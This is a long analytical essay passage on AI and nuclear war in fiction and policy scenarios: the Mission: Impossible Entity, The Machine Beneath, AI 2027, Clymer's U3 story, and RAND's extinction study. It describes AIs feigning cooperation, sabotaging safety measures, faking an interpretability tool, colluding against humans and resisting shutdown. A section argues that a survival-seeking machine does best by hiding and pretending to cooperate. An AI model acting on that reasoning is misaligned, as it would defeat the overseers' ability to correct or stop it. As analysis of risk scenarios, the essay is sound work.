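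Gizmodo's *15 Questions We Still Have About 'Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning'* asks what the cult was for, since all it contributes is two attacks that barely affect the plot. That is a fair complaint about the script, but followers would be very useful to a machine that forges evidence. Once leaders stop trusting their screens, they have to rely on the people in the room, which isn't safe if some of those people serve the machine. The film has both forged evidence and human followers, but nobody in the cult gives the president false advice, which might have done more harm than a gun.

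### Eight arsenals out of nine

Gabriel has lost the Entity's favour by failing to get the key, and he now wants to control the Entity himself. Hunt uses Gabriel's device to communicate with the Entity, which shows him a nuclear war and tells him it will control all the world's nuclear weapons within four days. It demands access to the Doomsday Vault, a data store in South Africa, so it can survive.

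Hunt is soon in American custody in a bunker at Mount Weather, Virginia. He asks Sloane to let him fetch the Entity's source code from the Sevastopol. Luther has written a virus, the "poison pill", that can neutralise the Entity when combined with that code. Sloane's cabinet objects, partly because the Entity has spread so far through the internet that destroying it might bring down the whole network. She secretly sends Hunt anyway.

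Meanwhile the nuclear powers lose control of their weapons one after another. GamesRadar+ lists North Korea, Israel, France and Pakistan among the first, then Russia, China and Britain. India loses control of its arsenal too. As the deadline approaches, only the United States still controls its missiles.

### The advisers' case for firing first

President Sloane's advisers recommend a pre-emptive strike on every country whose arsenal the Entity holds. They also propose destroying an American city. They argue that the Entity will soon have the American weapons too and will then fire everything, killing billions. A strike now, while Sloane still controls her missiles, might kill only millions if it crippled the other eight arsenals.

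The president faces the use-it-or-lose-it pressure that Kimball describes for missiles in silos, except that the danger is the Entity taking control of the American missiles, not incoming warheads destroying them. The targets are also unusual, because the eight governments aren't planning an attack and the Entity has taken their weapons.

The advisers compare millions of deaths with billions, which makes the answer look obvious, but the choice also depends on how likely each option is to prevent the war. Let *N* be the deaths in the war the Entity is planning, *M* the deaths from an American strike, *q* the chance that the strike prevents the war, and *p* the chance that Hunt does. For simplicity, assume that a failed strike leads to the full war and that Hunt can't help after the missiles are launched.

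- If Sloane strikes, the expected deaths are *qM* + (1 − *q*)*N*.
- If she waits, they are (1 − *p*)*N*.

Striking is expected to kill fewer people only when *p* is less than *q*(1 − *M*/*N*). Suppose, for illustration, that the strike would kill 100 million people and the war 5 billion, so that *M*/*N* is 2 per cent. If the strike were certain to work, Sloane should wait only if Hunt's chance of success were above 98 per cent, and nobody would put it that high. If the strike had an even chance of working, the threshold would be 49 per cent. If it had one chance in ten, the threshold would be just under 10 per cent.

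So the advisers put too much weight on the gap between millions and billions of deaths. The choice depends mostly on whether bombing eight countries is more likely to stop the Entity than Hunt is, and there are good reasons to doubt that the bombing would work. The Entity could fire the weapons it already holds as soon as it detected the American launch. Submarines at sea would survive, and Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. The strike might still work if it destroyed the command centres through which the Entity gives its orders, or if the Entity didn't dare to fire before it reached the vault. The advisers would need to be fairly confident of one or the other before killing millions of people.

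GamesRadar+ calls the plan to bomb an American city "a twisted gesture of goodwill". It resembles the sacrifice of New York in *Fail-Safe*, but that sacrifice had a purpose because the Soviets could still retaliate. In *The Final Reckoning*, the other governments have already lost the weapons to retaliate, so an American city would be destroyed for the sake of relations with whoever survived.

### Why Sloane refuses

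Sloane prepares to authorise the strike, then closes the lid over the button and says, "Today…I choose not to attack." The unsigned list *Best Quotes From Mission Impossible The Final Reckoning* reads this as Sloane putting all her faith in Hunt. That fits her earlier decision to give him a few days, which she made while already considering a pre-emptive strike, according to The Federalist's *Why Mission Impossible The Final Reckoning Should Have Killed Off Ethan Hunt* (2025).

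Besides waiting, the president orders the military to take the American weapons offline, an option missing from her advisers' argument. If this works, it kills nobody, doesn't change Hunt's chances and keeps the American missiles out of the Entity's war. It wouldn't prevent the war, since the Entity already has Russia's huge arsenal, and it would leave the United States without a deterrent. But the Entity holds everyone else's weapons, so it's hard to say whom the United States would still be deterring.

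Sloane's refusal also seems to rest on the difference between killing people and failing to save them, which a president who cared only about the expected number of deaths would ignore. If she strikes, she will certainly kill millions of innocent people. If she doesn't, the Entity may kill far more, but somebody may still stop it. The film presents her choice as right, and it ends with a recorded message from Luther about kindness, trust and mutual understanding.

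Hunt stops the Entity, but his success doesn't show that Sloane judged the odds well. He succeeds only because he takes the poison pill from Gabriel on a biplane in mid-air, and Grace, a former pickpocket, then pulls out a data drive within a tenth of a second. If either had been slightly slower, Sloane's advisers would have looked right.

### What the president's choice adds

The Entity takes over the American arsenal despite Sloane's order and could launch without her, which makes this *seizure*. It has really seized the other arsenals too, so her advisers aren't responding to a false warning. This isn't quite *coercion*, because the Entity's only demand, for access to the vault, is made to Hunt rather than to her.

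The film's ending would hardly change without Sloane. The Entity would still take the weapons, wait until it could reach the vault and fall into Hunt's trap. But her choice decides whether millions of people die before he gets there. Her dilemma also shows how a machine could provoke a nuclear war without lying to anyone, by taking weapons in a particular order and letting the last government that still had any watch it happen. If the Entity left America until last for this reason, it was manipulating Sloane through fear, but the American arsenal may just have been the hardest to break into.

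A problem with the first explanation is that an American strike before the Entity was safe would have hit the command centres and networks it depended on. The Entity therefore had good reason to want Sloane to hold her fire until it reached the vault and could fire the weapons itself. Her order to disconnect the missiles, though, went against its interests.

That may explain why the bodyguard tries to kill Sloane, which GamesRadar+ says he does after she refuses to launch. She has also just told the military to disconnect the weapons, and the confusion he causes gives the Entity time to finish taking them over. Delaying the disconnection therefore seems a more likely motive than wanting the strike. General Sidney, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, kills the bodyguard and dies of his own wound.

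### A bunker, but no reason for the war

In the first film, the Entity doesn't seem to want a war. SlashFilm's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning's Big Bad Is A Different (And Timely) Kind Of Adversary* argues that it wants to be left alone and to stop anyone from using it, but says it might change its mind in the sequel. Looper's *Mission: Impossible 7 – Who Is 'The Entity'?* concludes that nobody knows what it wants. By the second film, the Entity sees itself as a kind of god and plans to wipe out humanity, though GamesRadar+ still finds the details unclear.

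The Entity's wish to shelter in a vault explains when it will launch the missiles, but not why it wants a war. The vault preserves an enormous store of human knowledge, and the Entity expects to be safe there while the missiles fall. It needs shelter only because it is about to start the war. Without a war, it could carry on living in the world's computers, which people power and repair for it.

The film never establishes why the Entity wants a nuclear war. Self-defence is the most obvious explanation, since Hunt wants to kill it and several governments want to own it. But Luther says only Hunt wants it dead, and killing billions of people would be an extreme way to stop one man. The cult expects a better civilisation afterwards, but that may just be what its members want to hear. The film also never shows who would keep the vault's power on.

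The Entity's need for the bunker is also its weakness. An AI spread across the whole internet is almost impossible to catch, but one that must enter a particular building by a particular time can be trapped there. Luther has built a drive to hold the Entity, and Hunt's team connects it at the vault. When Hunt plugs the poison pill into the source code, the Entity enters the drive instead of the vault's computers. The Entity has deceived everyone else, but here it is deceived too. Like the crew of the Sevastopol, it has little time and no independent way to check what it is shown.

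### The film-makers and their critics

The Entity may have such a vague motive because it wasn't originally a character. In 2018 or 2019, McQuarrie and Cruise were looking for a threat the series hadn't used, and they discussed information technology. They had already done nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to SlashFilm's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission: Impossible 7 – Dead Reckoning's AI Bad Guy To The Cold War*. McQuarrie told Cruise that the idea would have been "too intellectual for most people" a few years earlier, according to Gizmodo. During the pandemic, Cruise told McQuarrie he felt there was another villain in the story besides Gabriel. McQuarrie told Empire that they had known technology was the weapon but hadn't known it was a character.

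The vagueness may also be partly deliberate. In Creative Screenwriting's *Erik Jendresen Talks Mission Impossible 7*, McQuarrie's co-writer says he drew on horror, including the fear of the unknown. A villain with a clear plan would evoke less of that fear. Audiences had their own reasons to be nervous by the time the first film came out. McQuarrie said he was "a little freaked out" that the film and the technology had developed at the same rate, according to Looper's *Why Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning's A.I. Villain Has The Cast & Director Freaked Out*.

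Favourable critics have mostly written about the forgeries. The Conversation's reviewer thought a threat to truth and reality made an intriguing and timely villain. Film Colossus reads the second film as a story about digital misinformation and compares the cult to QAnon, the American conspiracy movement. In the Taipei Times, Lee Ya-ching, a professor of marketing communication, finds four fears in the first film: that information is no longer secure, that machines are always watching, that they can pass for something friendlier than they are, and that they will replace people. She reasonably leaves out nuclear war, which the first film hardly mentions.

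Critics have been harsher about the war plot. Gizmodo points out that the characters spend much of the second film worrying about what will happen to the world's infrastructure if the Entity goes offline. When it does, the power goes out briefly and comes back. This spares Sloane's cabinet scrutiny, because the film never has to show whether they were right to fear Hunt's plan. SlashFilm's *Every Major Mission: Impossible Villain, Ranked* objects on more practical grounds that an AI villain leaves the story with few options because Cruise can't punch it.

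Others object to how much depends on Hunt. The newsletter The Wider Angle cites the *Independent*'s Clarisse Loughrey, who thinks the second film lacks any scepticism about saviours. The newsletter's writer disagrees, because Gabriel reveals that Hunt helped to create the Entity years earlier by stealing a prototype to save his wife. Hunt also gets his plan from the visions the Entity shows him, so he may be doing what it wants. The film gives this attractive reading little support, since the plan works and the Entity ends up in a box.

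Nuclear policy specialists have paid the films less attention than film critics have. *Mission Impossible(s)*, a podcast from the nuclear weapons policy group Ploughshares, devoted an episode to the series. Its producer, Rebecka Green, and her colleague Alex Hall discussed the growing role of nuclear weapons in the films, the treatment of AI in *The Final Reckoning* and why audiences like the idea of a hero who can stop the bomb. Having a hero makes Sloane's decision easier, because without Hunt *p* would be close to zero and she would have had to answer her advisers on the merits of the strike.

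Hunt spends two films insisting that nobody should control the Entity, but at the end he walks away with it trapped in his pocket. The Federalist and Gizmodo both complain about the lack of closure, and Gizmodo asks why he doesn't just destroy the Entity.

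## Scenarios written by AI researchers and military analysts

The *Mission: Impossible* films never explain why the Entity wants a nuclear war. People who write fiction to influence policy have to explain the machine's motives, because they want officials to believe that something similar could happen. Most of their machines rely on reports, answers and recommendations that busy people find useful, rather than on forged voices or stolen missiles.

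### How two advisory systems start a war

*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes a nuclear war that lasts less than two hours and that no person or machine set out to start. The three writers were American officers, one of them a submarine captain, and they published the story with their own analysis in *PRISM*, a National Defense University journal.

In the story, the United States and China both use AI to combine intelligence from sensors, social media, markets and human sources, and to recommend a response. The American system is called the Enhanced Autonomous Recommendation System (EARS), and the Chinese one is the Advanced Military Advisory System (AMAS). Earlier systems had performed very well, and Israel had used one to defeat a Syrian attack, so the Americans start using EARS in January 2024, before they finish testing it. Neither system can fire a weapon,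 but China lets AMAS directly control logistics, cyber operations, satellites and energy supplies, so AMAS can raise the country's readiness without human approval.

The crisis comes on 17 May 2024, in the South China Sea.

| Local time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with secret weapons aboard |
| 04:45 | An American aircraft carrier and its escorts enter the area |
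| 04:47 | EARS reports Chinese cyber intrusions, automated logistics starting up, satellites manoeuvring and power surging at railgun sites |
| 05:00 | American commanders and the White House are discussing a response |
| 05:05 | AMAS reports heavier communications between American bases, commanders and Washington |
| 05:15 | On EARS's advice, American leaders raise the threat level and order a show of force |
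| 05:20 | On AMAS's advice, Chinese leaders authorise a strike on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases |
| 05:20:07 | EARS warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 06:24 | The nuclear exchange is over, and millions of people are dead |

The early reports of Chinese satellites manoeuvring and American commanders talking more are accurate. But the Chinese preparations are probably AMAS's own precautions, which no Chinese leader ordered, and EARS treats them as a sign of what China's leaders intend. EARS's alert, in turn, probably prompted the American communications that AMAS treats as a warning. Each side's reaction to a warning therefore triggers a new warning on the other side.

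In this scenario, Chinese leaders strike pre-emptively because they have true reports but are wrong about what the Americans want. Nobody invents an attack or forges a document, and the machines have no interest in misleading anyone, so it doesn't fit any of the five routes to war described earlier. The checks that ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 wouldn't have helped, because a second sensor would have confirmed what the first one showed.

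EARS learned mainly by competing against versions of itself, as game-playing programs do, and this may have made the mistake more likely. A system trained this way could become very good at predicting an opponent that reasons as it does, but be much worse at predicting a government that is confused, divided or bluffing.

According to the narrator, EARS correctly predicted that China would answer the nuclear strike with one of its own but spare the American mainland. Millions of people died anyway, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't have saved them. The fault lay in recommending a short nuclear war to end an apparently conventional attack. WOPR's scoring in *WarGames* raises the same problem, since a machine's advice depends on which losses its designers programmed it to accept.

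### Advice that nobody can explain afterwards

After the war, both governments secretly try to find out why their systems gave the advice they did. The developers say that they had no time to update the software that was supposed to explain the systems' reasoning. Even with it, they probably couldn't have reconstructed every step. Both countries scrap their systems, but other countries keep developing them, and soon almost every country has one.

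Price and colleagues think this would be new in the history of war, because after earlier miscalculations somebody could at least ask the people responsible how they had reached their decisions. The contrast isn't quite that sharp, since people can lie or forget. But NORAD learned from the 1979 false alarm to keep test tapes off its main system, whereas the developers of EARS wouldn't know what to change.

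The story compares the leaders' trust in EARS to a driver's trust in a map application, which usually picks a good route for reasons the driver never sees. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. The authors also give the real example of Man Group, an investment firm that isolated a trading system because its engineers couldn't explain the trades. The firm began to use it widely after test runs made consistent profits, not because anyone had found a way to explain every trade.

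The comparison makes the leaders' trust believable, but it also shows why they should have been more careful. An investment firm can watch a system make many trades and can afford to lose money on some of them, but no government has a record of nuclear crises long enough to test an adviser on. Success at predicting troop movements or winning a conventional battle is weak evidence of good judgment about when to use nuclear weapons.

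American policy and the international talks on autonomous weapons focus on weapons that can attack without human approval. EARS would satisfy those rules because people authorise every strike. The authors therefore want to extend the rules to advisory systems, require an explanation for each recommendation, and build in delays before each escalation in a crisis. They also suggest an international ban on using such systems to recommend strategic attacks.

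In the story, that ban would have stopped AMAS from proposing the strike on the bases and EARS from proposing the nuclear one. It wouldn't have stopped EARS from warning that China might attack, and that warning led to the American show of force. A simpler suggestion, having the system advise leaders to call the other side, might have helped more. Beijing could have explained that a computer had started its preparations and stopped them to prove it.

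According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), President Biden and President Xi agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes the agreement more narrowly, as a promise that AI should never have the authority to start a launch. EARS takes part in the decision but has no authority to start a launch, so it would break the agreement only as Chatham House describes it.

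The AI Frontiers article argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, so AI does not and never will have the role it is given in films and experiments with simulated crises. This is a good reason to doubt that a president would simply follow a computer's recommendation, but it is a weaker objection to *The Machine Beneath*, where leaders make political decisions about a crisis that machines have described to them. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, comes closer to the story's concern because it argues that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

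### Artificial Escalation and the time that AI was supposed to save

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released a short film with a similar plot, *Artificial Escalation*, in 2023. It is set in 2032, when America and China have both built AI into their nuclear command systems. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial Escalation* (2023), an article published alongside the film, they did this to give commanders better intelligence and more time to make decisions. Instead, American, Chinese and Taiwanese officers find that everything has sped up, and they can't work out what is happening in time to prevent a catastrophe.

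The officers lose the time they expected to gain because both sides have the new systems. If only one side could analyse a crisis in a minute, its leaders could spend longer thinking, but when both can, each has to worry that the other will act first. In *The Machine Beneath*, Chinese leaders approve an attack five minutes after the Americans order their show of force, because they think an American strike could begin at any moment.

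The institute published a written backstory to go with the film and cited the film in a policy paper, Future of Life Institute (2023), as a dramatised account of escalation. The paper points out that leaders may act on an AI capability they wrongly believe the enemy has, which applies to several of these scenarios. A government that wrongly believes its rival can find all its hidden missile launchers may feel the same use-it-or-lose-it pressure that silos create. A film can make that fear easier to imagine, but the institute's own fiction isn't evidence of how likely such a fear is to arise.

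### U3 starts a conventional war

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Joshua Clymer (2025) imagines an AI called U3 that wants a war. The podcast host Faggella, in *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, introduces Clymer as a safety researcher at Redwood Research who used to work at METR. Both organisations study the risks of advanced AI. In Clymer's story, U3 automates most of its developer's research. People at the company worry about its goals and can't follow its reasoning, but they carry on because they are competing with other companies and countries.

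U3 pretends to cooperate while it takes control of the company's computers and sabotages the safety measures. It also spreads copies of itself, including to rival countries. Then it uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers. According to an AI-written abstract of the story in an online bibliography, the war is meant to neutralise human resistance.

U3 uses engineered diseases to kill most people, so the war doesn't have to. Some of the pathogens are "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. As societies collapse, U3 builds strength from hidden industrial bases with help from human collaborators. It eventually outpaces the remaining governments and confines the few survivors to places it controls.

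This plan gives U3 good reasons to prefer a conventional war. A nuclear war could destroy many of the power stations, factories and computers U3 needs, while a disease would leave them standing. A conventional war would still distract governments and turn them against each other when they most need to cooperate. U3 also has less reason than Skynet to risk provoking a missile strike that could destroy it, because it has prepared another weapon.

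Keeping the war conventional would be difficult, though. The forgeries would have to frighten leaders enough to make them fight, but not so much that they use nuclear weapons. A government that believes a forged invasion plan might also believe that its missiles are in danger. U3 would have to keep influencing both sides after the fighting began, when their armed forces would be reacting to real losses as well as invented threats. If it lost control, it could start the nuclear war it had reason to avoid.

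### AI 2027, whose machines would rather not fight

*AI 2027* (2025) tells a longer story about an AI that gains power by giving good advice. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the "race" ending, one of two, AI wipes out humanity without a nuclear war or any other war between states.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains an AI called Agent-4 to succeed at difficult research. The company also trains it to be honest, but can check this only in some kinds of work. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It doesn't hate people, but it has almost no concern for them. When OpenBrain asks it to help build its successor, Agent-5, it secretly gives the new AI the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Power and survival are *instrumental goals* for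 Agent-4, as they are for Asimov's Machines, but they serve its research instead of human welfare.

Agent-5 soon advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. It tailors its advice to its own interests and arranges small political favours. AI 2027 deliberately describes its methods as ordinary lobbying done extremely well, rather than a power to talk anyone into anything, and says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials already want to believe that it is safe, and they are more worried about China and the voters.

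Agent-5 also fakes the evidence that might expose it. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a tool it builds to show people what an AI is thinking. The tool gives the right answer in every test, but it falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Susan Calvin had to guess at the Machines' motives from the results of their advice. Agent-5's overseers seem to be able to see its thoughts, but they are relying on a tool that Agent-5 built.

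In 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then convinces American generals that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons, including the means for a nuclear first strike, and offers to build weapons to counter them. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The generals set aside their doubts about removing humans from military decisions, and both countries give AI control of huge new industrial zones.

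The AIs are manipulating both governments, but their warnings may not be fabricated intelligence, because each government's response helps to make the other's fears come true. By 2029, both countries have swarms of lethal drones, new missiles and new missile defences. EARS and AMAS also turn one country's precautions into warnings for the other, but they do so by accident. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 benefit from it, because most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories, which the AIs run.

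The two countries' AIs don't want the weapons used against each other. In 2029 they propose a treaty under which both countries will replace them with a new AI, Consensus-1, which supposedly cares about everybody but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. The treaty ends the arms race, so the AIs get what they want from peace as well as from the threat of war. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

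Agent-5 could probably attempt a coup in late 2027, but it waits because people might still be able to switch it off. According to the scenario's notes, it cares much more about reliability than speed while humans have nuclear weapons and other physical advantages. Unlike Skynet and the Entity, which treat the world's missiles as a means of getting rid of people, Agent-5 has to worry about people using them against it.

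The arms race is therefore a strange choice for such a cautious machine. The notes suggest its new weapons could include thousands of undersea drones that follow enemy submarines, ready to sink them. That would give the enemy's leaders the same reason to fire first. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 may trust themselves to prevent this because they advise both sides, but the story doesn't show how they would calm a frightened general. The AIs don't introduce the danger, since earlier in the story the Pentagon plans attacks on Chinese data centres and Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan.

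### Whether more detail makes a scenario more probable

All these scenarios have far more procedural detail than the films, but adding detail cannot make a story more likely to come true. Suppose a story needs eight things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it falls to about 0.4 per cent. A detailed story can still seem more likely than a vague one because it is easier to picture.

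Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a particular story in detail is still useful, even if the story is unlikely. The *AI 2027* website describes the scenario as one of many possible futures. According to a note added in November 2025, the authors thought at publication that 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

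An unlikely story can still reveal a serious danger if many other stories lead to the same outcome. It can also draw attention to an overlooked cause. *The Machine Beneath* identifies a particular fault, in which one country's computer mistakes another country's automatic precautions for preparations for war. This is more useful to officials than a general warning that AI might worsen a crisis, because they could check their own systems for the fault.

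Detail also makes it easier to find mistakes. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They argue that the project would have lost much of its value if they had written only that a superintelligent machine would find some way to win. In an earlier scenario, from 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted several developments, including restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This record is a reason to take his technical forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show that he can predict how generals will respond to an AI's advice.

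The detail is also uneven. *AI 2027* estimates that when Chinese spies steal an AI model, about 25 servers would each leak about 4 per cent of it in less than two hours. A computer security expert could judge whether that would work. But the story spends only a few sentences on how Agent-5 overcomes the generals' reluctance to hand over military decisions. The technical parts can make the political parts seem better supported than they are.

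The Future of Life Institute's backstory to *Artificial Escalation* gives references and notes for the events in its timeline and says that it draws on real events and research. These sources can show that particular developments are realistic, but not that one would lead to the next.

*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI and nuclear decisions, and the fictional AI in its opening scene both use detail to persuade. In the scene, a president asks the AI, called Prometheus, for advice. It recommends setting off a small nuclear weapon underwater as a warning, and estimates a 73.7 per cent chance of deterring the enemy and a 14.2 per cent risk of escalation. The intelligence director is impressed that its projections have a higher resolution than any human team's, but that doesn't make them accurate, and there is no record of similar strikes to justify a decimal place. Prometheus also gives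 no figures for doing nothing, so the president can't tell whether a one-in-seven risk of escalation is better or worse than the alternative. The scene ends before she decides, and the article then states, "This is not science fiction."

*The Machine Beneath* also leaves out how American leaders make the decision that matters most, whether to launch a nuclear strike. It gives the second at which EARS detects the Chinese attack and the number of seconds before the missiles arrive. But after EARS recommends a nuclear strike, the next time given is 06:24, when the war is over. The authors say that American leaders authorised the strike, but never show the president hearing the advice, anyone objecting to it, or what made it convincing.

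## What the machines want, and whether nuclear war would serve it

In *The Machine Beneath*, two advisory systems cause a nuclear war that neither has any reason to want. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wants people out of its way but avoids a nuclear war. Many of the other machines also have good reasons to avoid one. The table groups the main cases by motive.

| Motive | Machines | What nuclear war would do for it | Does the plot need malice? |
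|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | Asimov's Machines, Dick's leadys | Defeat it | No |
| Literal goal | Colossus, if its designers told it to prevent all war | Defeat it, although the threat of war helps | No |
| Winning a game | WOPR in *WarGames* | Nothing, unless its scoring counts some wars as victories | No |
| Self-preservation | Skynet in *Terminator 2*, Agent-5 in *AI 2027* | Kill people who might switch it off, but also destroy things it needs | No |
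| Unexplained hostility | The computer in Cameron's 1982 outline, the Entity in *The Final Reckoning* | Satisfy it, at least in part | Yes |
| No motive of its own | EARS and AMAS in *The Machine Beneath*, Peace Walker | Nothing | No |

Some of these placements are debatable. Colossus may want to rule as well as keep the peace. Skynet in *Terminator 3* plans its attack before anyone threatens it, so it could belong with the hostile machines. In his outline, Cameron gives the computer a reason of sorts, contempt for human folly, but never explains where the contempt came from.

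A story that explains a war by the machine's hostility has to assume that the machine wants people dead. A writer who wants a believable machine to start a nuclear war on purpose usually has to rely on self-preservation, because almost any job could give a machine a reason to protect itself.

### How an ordinary job can give a machine a reason to survive

Evolution gave people a fear of death, but a machine has no such history. The argument that it might protect itself anyway starts from its work. Suppose engineers build a machine to find cures for diseases:

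1. It will find more cures if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown.
2. It will find more cures if nobody gives it a different job, so it has a reason to resist changes to its goal.
3. It will find more cures with more computers, electricity and money, so it has a reason to acquire them.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that proves theorems or defends a country. It could pursue survival and resources as *instrumental goals*, without fearing death or loving power. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, mentions two versions of this idea. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive in AI systems. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it could emerge in a superintelligent machine without anyone programming it in.

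Eden warns that Omohundro's argument makes several assumptions, and not every machine would satisfy them. A machine with a limited job, such as shooting down one missile, gains nothing by surviving once it has finished. A machine that ranks obeying a shutdown order above its task would work against its own priorities by resisting one. A shutdown would even serve the disease-curing machine's goal if its replacement has the same goal and is better at the work. A defender of the argument could reply that engineers might try to build in such limits and fail, as Asimov's engineers did when they ranked self-preservation last.

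The films also go far beyond the argument, which shows that survival would be useful to many machines, but not how much they would destroy to survive or which method they would choose. A machine could copy itself, bribe its operators, or do its job so well that nobody wants to switch it off. Asimov's Machines rely mainly on being useful and never need a weapon.

### Hostile machines and indifferent ones

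A hostile machine wants to harm people as an end in itself. An indifferent machine doesn't care whether they live or die, so it kills them when they are in its way or when it wants something they are using. If people could no longer interfere and had nothing it wanted, an indifferent machine would have no reason to hurt them, but a hostile one would keep hurting them.

Eden argues that the risk from advanced AI comes from indifference. According to the report, nearly all serious accounts of superintelligence reject the idea that a machine would spontaneously turn hostile, on the grounds that it projects human traits onto software. The report's example of this mistake is *Terminator*, in which Skynet sends robots to chase crowds and gun them down.

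That is a fair description of what viewers see, but Skynet doesn't have to be malevolent to act as it does in the first two films. A machine that placed no value on people, and expected any survivor to try to switch it off, would hunt the survivors too. The Entity is a better example for Eden's purpose. An indifferent machine would destroy the computers it runs on only for something it valued more, and the film never gives the Entity such a reason.

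The distinction also affects how people could prevent a war. An indifferent machine starts a war only if that serves its goal better than the alternatives, so its operators can try to make war harmful to that goal or unnecessary for it. For example, they could keep the machine dependent on power stations that wouldn't survive. Such measures wouldn't stop a machine that cared more about killing people than about its own survival. But an indifferent machine can still be dangerous, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, which kills nearly everyone without hating them.

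### Why a machine would usually do better to hide

Suppose a machine that controls nuclear weapons cares only about its own survival and learns that its operators plan to shut it down. It has three options. The figures are invented for illustration.

| What the machine does | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| Waits for the shutdown | 10% |
| Starts a nuclear war | 30% |
| Hides, by pretending to cooperate or copying itself elsewhere | 60% |

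With these figures, war triples the machine's chance of survival compared with waiting, which is the alternative usually presented in the films. But hiding gives it twice the chance that war does. War becomes the best choice only if the chance of surviving by hiding falls below 30 per cent, so a writer who needs the machine to choose war has to rule out hiding.

In *Terminator 2*, the operators panic and try to pull the plug. Even then, 30 per cent may be too high, given how long Russia's missiles would take to arrive. Colossus can't leave its mountain, but it can threaten its operators, which is safer than fighting them.

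The war is harder to justify in *Terminator 3* and *The Final Reckoning*. Skynet has already spread across the internet and has no core to destroy, and the Entity is almost as hard to catch, so both could have stayed hidden. U3 and Agent-5 follow the strategy recommended in the table much more closely, because they pretend to cooperate until people can no longer stop them.

Hiding also lets the machine start a war later, as long as it keeps its weapons, whereas it can't undo a war once it starts one. But a machine that is about to lose its weapons faces the same use-it-or-lose-it pressure as a government with vulnerable silos, so operators who announce that they will disconnect the missiles next week could provoke the attack they fear.

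War looks even worse if the machine wants to survive only as a means to some other goal. Let *w* be the share of that goal it could still achieve after the war, with *w* equal to 1 if the world were undamaged. Starting a war is worth 0.3*w*, compared with 0.1 for waiting and 0.6 for hiding. If the war destroyed three-quarters of what the machine needed, *w* would be 0.25 and starting the war would be worth 0.075, which is less than waiting, even though waiting would probably end in a shutdown.

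### What a nuclear war would leave behind

In 2025 the RAND Corporation published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. One of its researchers, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, but not whether it would try.

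The team concluded that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The team took diseases more seriously because a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 per cent lethality. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also thought a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

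These findings count against nuclear war as a method for a machine that wants everybody dead. The war would be an enormous catastrophe but would probably leave survivors, who would then have a strong reason to destroy the machine. It could still be part of a larger plan. In an extract from its report in The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine several methods.

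Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of physical systems that could cause it, and persuade people to help while hiding its actions. It would also have to keep running without human support, because killing the last survivors would take time after society had collapsed.

The last requirement is a problem for almost every machine in these stories. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and chip factories need very pure chemicals, precise machinery and engineers who know how to use it. A computer with its own reactor, like the one in the film of *Colossus*, could run for years after a war, but it couldn't replace its own chips. To do without people, a machine would need its own robots, mines and factories, and a nuclear war could destroy those too.

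A machine that chose all the targets could spare the places it needed. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet gives up that advantage by letting the Russians decide where their missiles land, and therefore which power stations survive.

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that RAND set too high a standard, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000. Once an AI had taken control, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone, if it wanted to.

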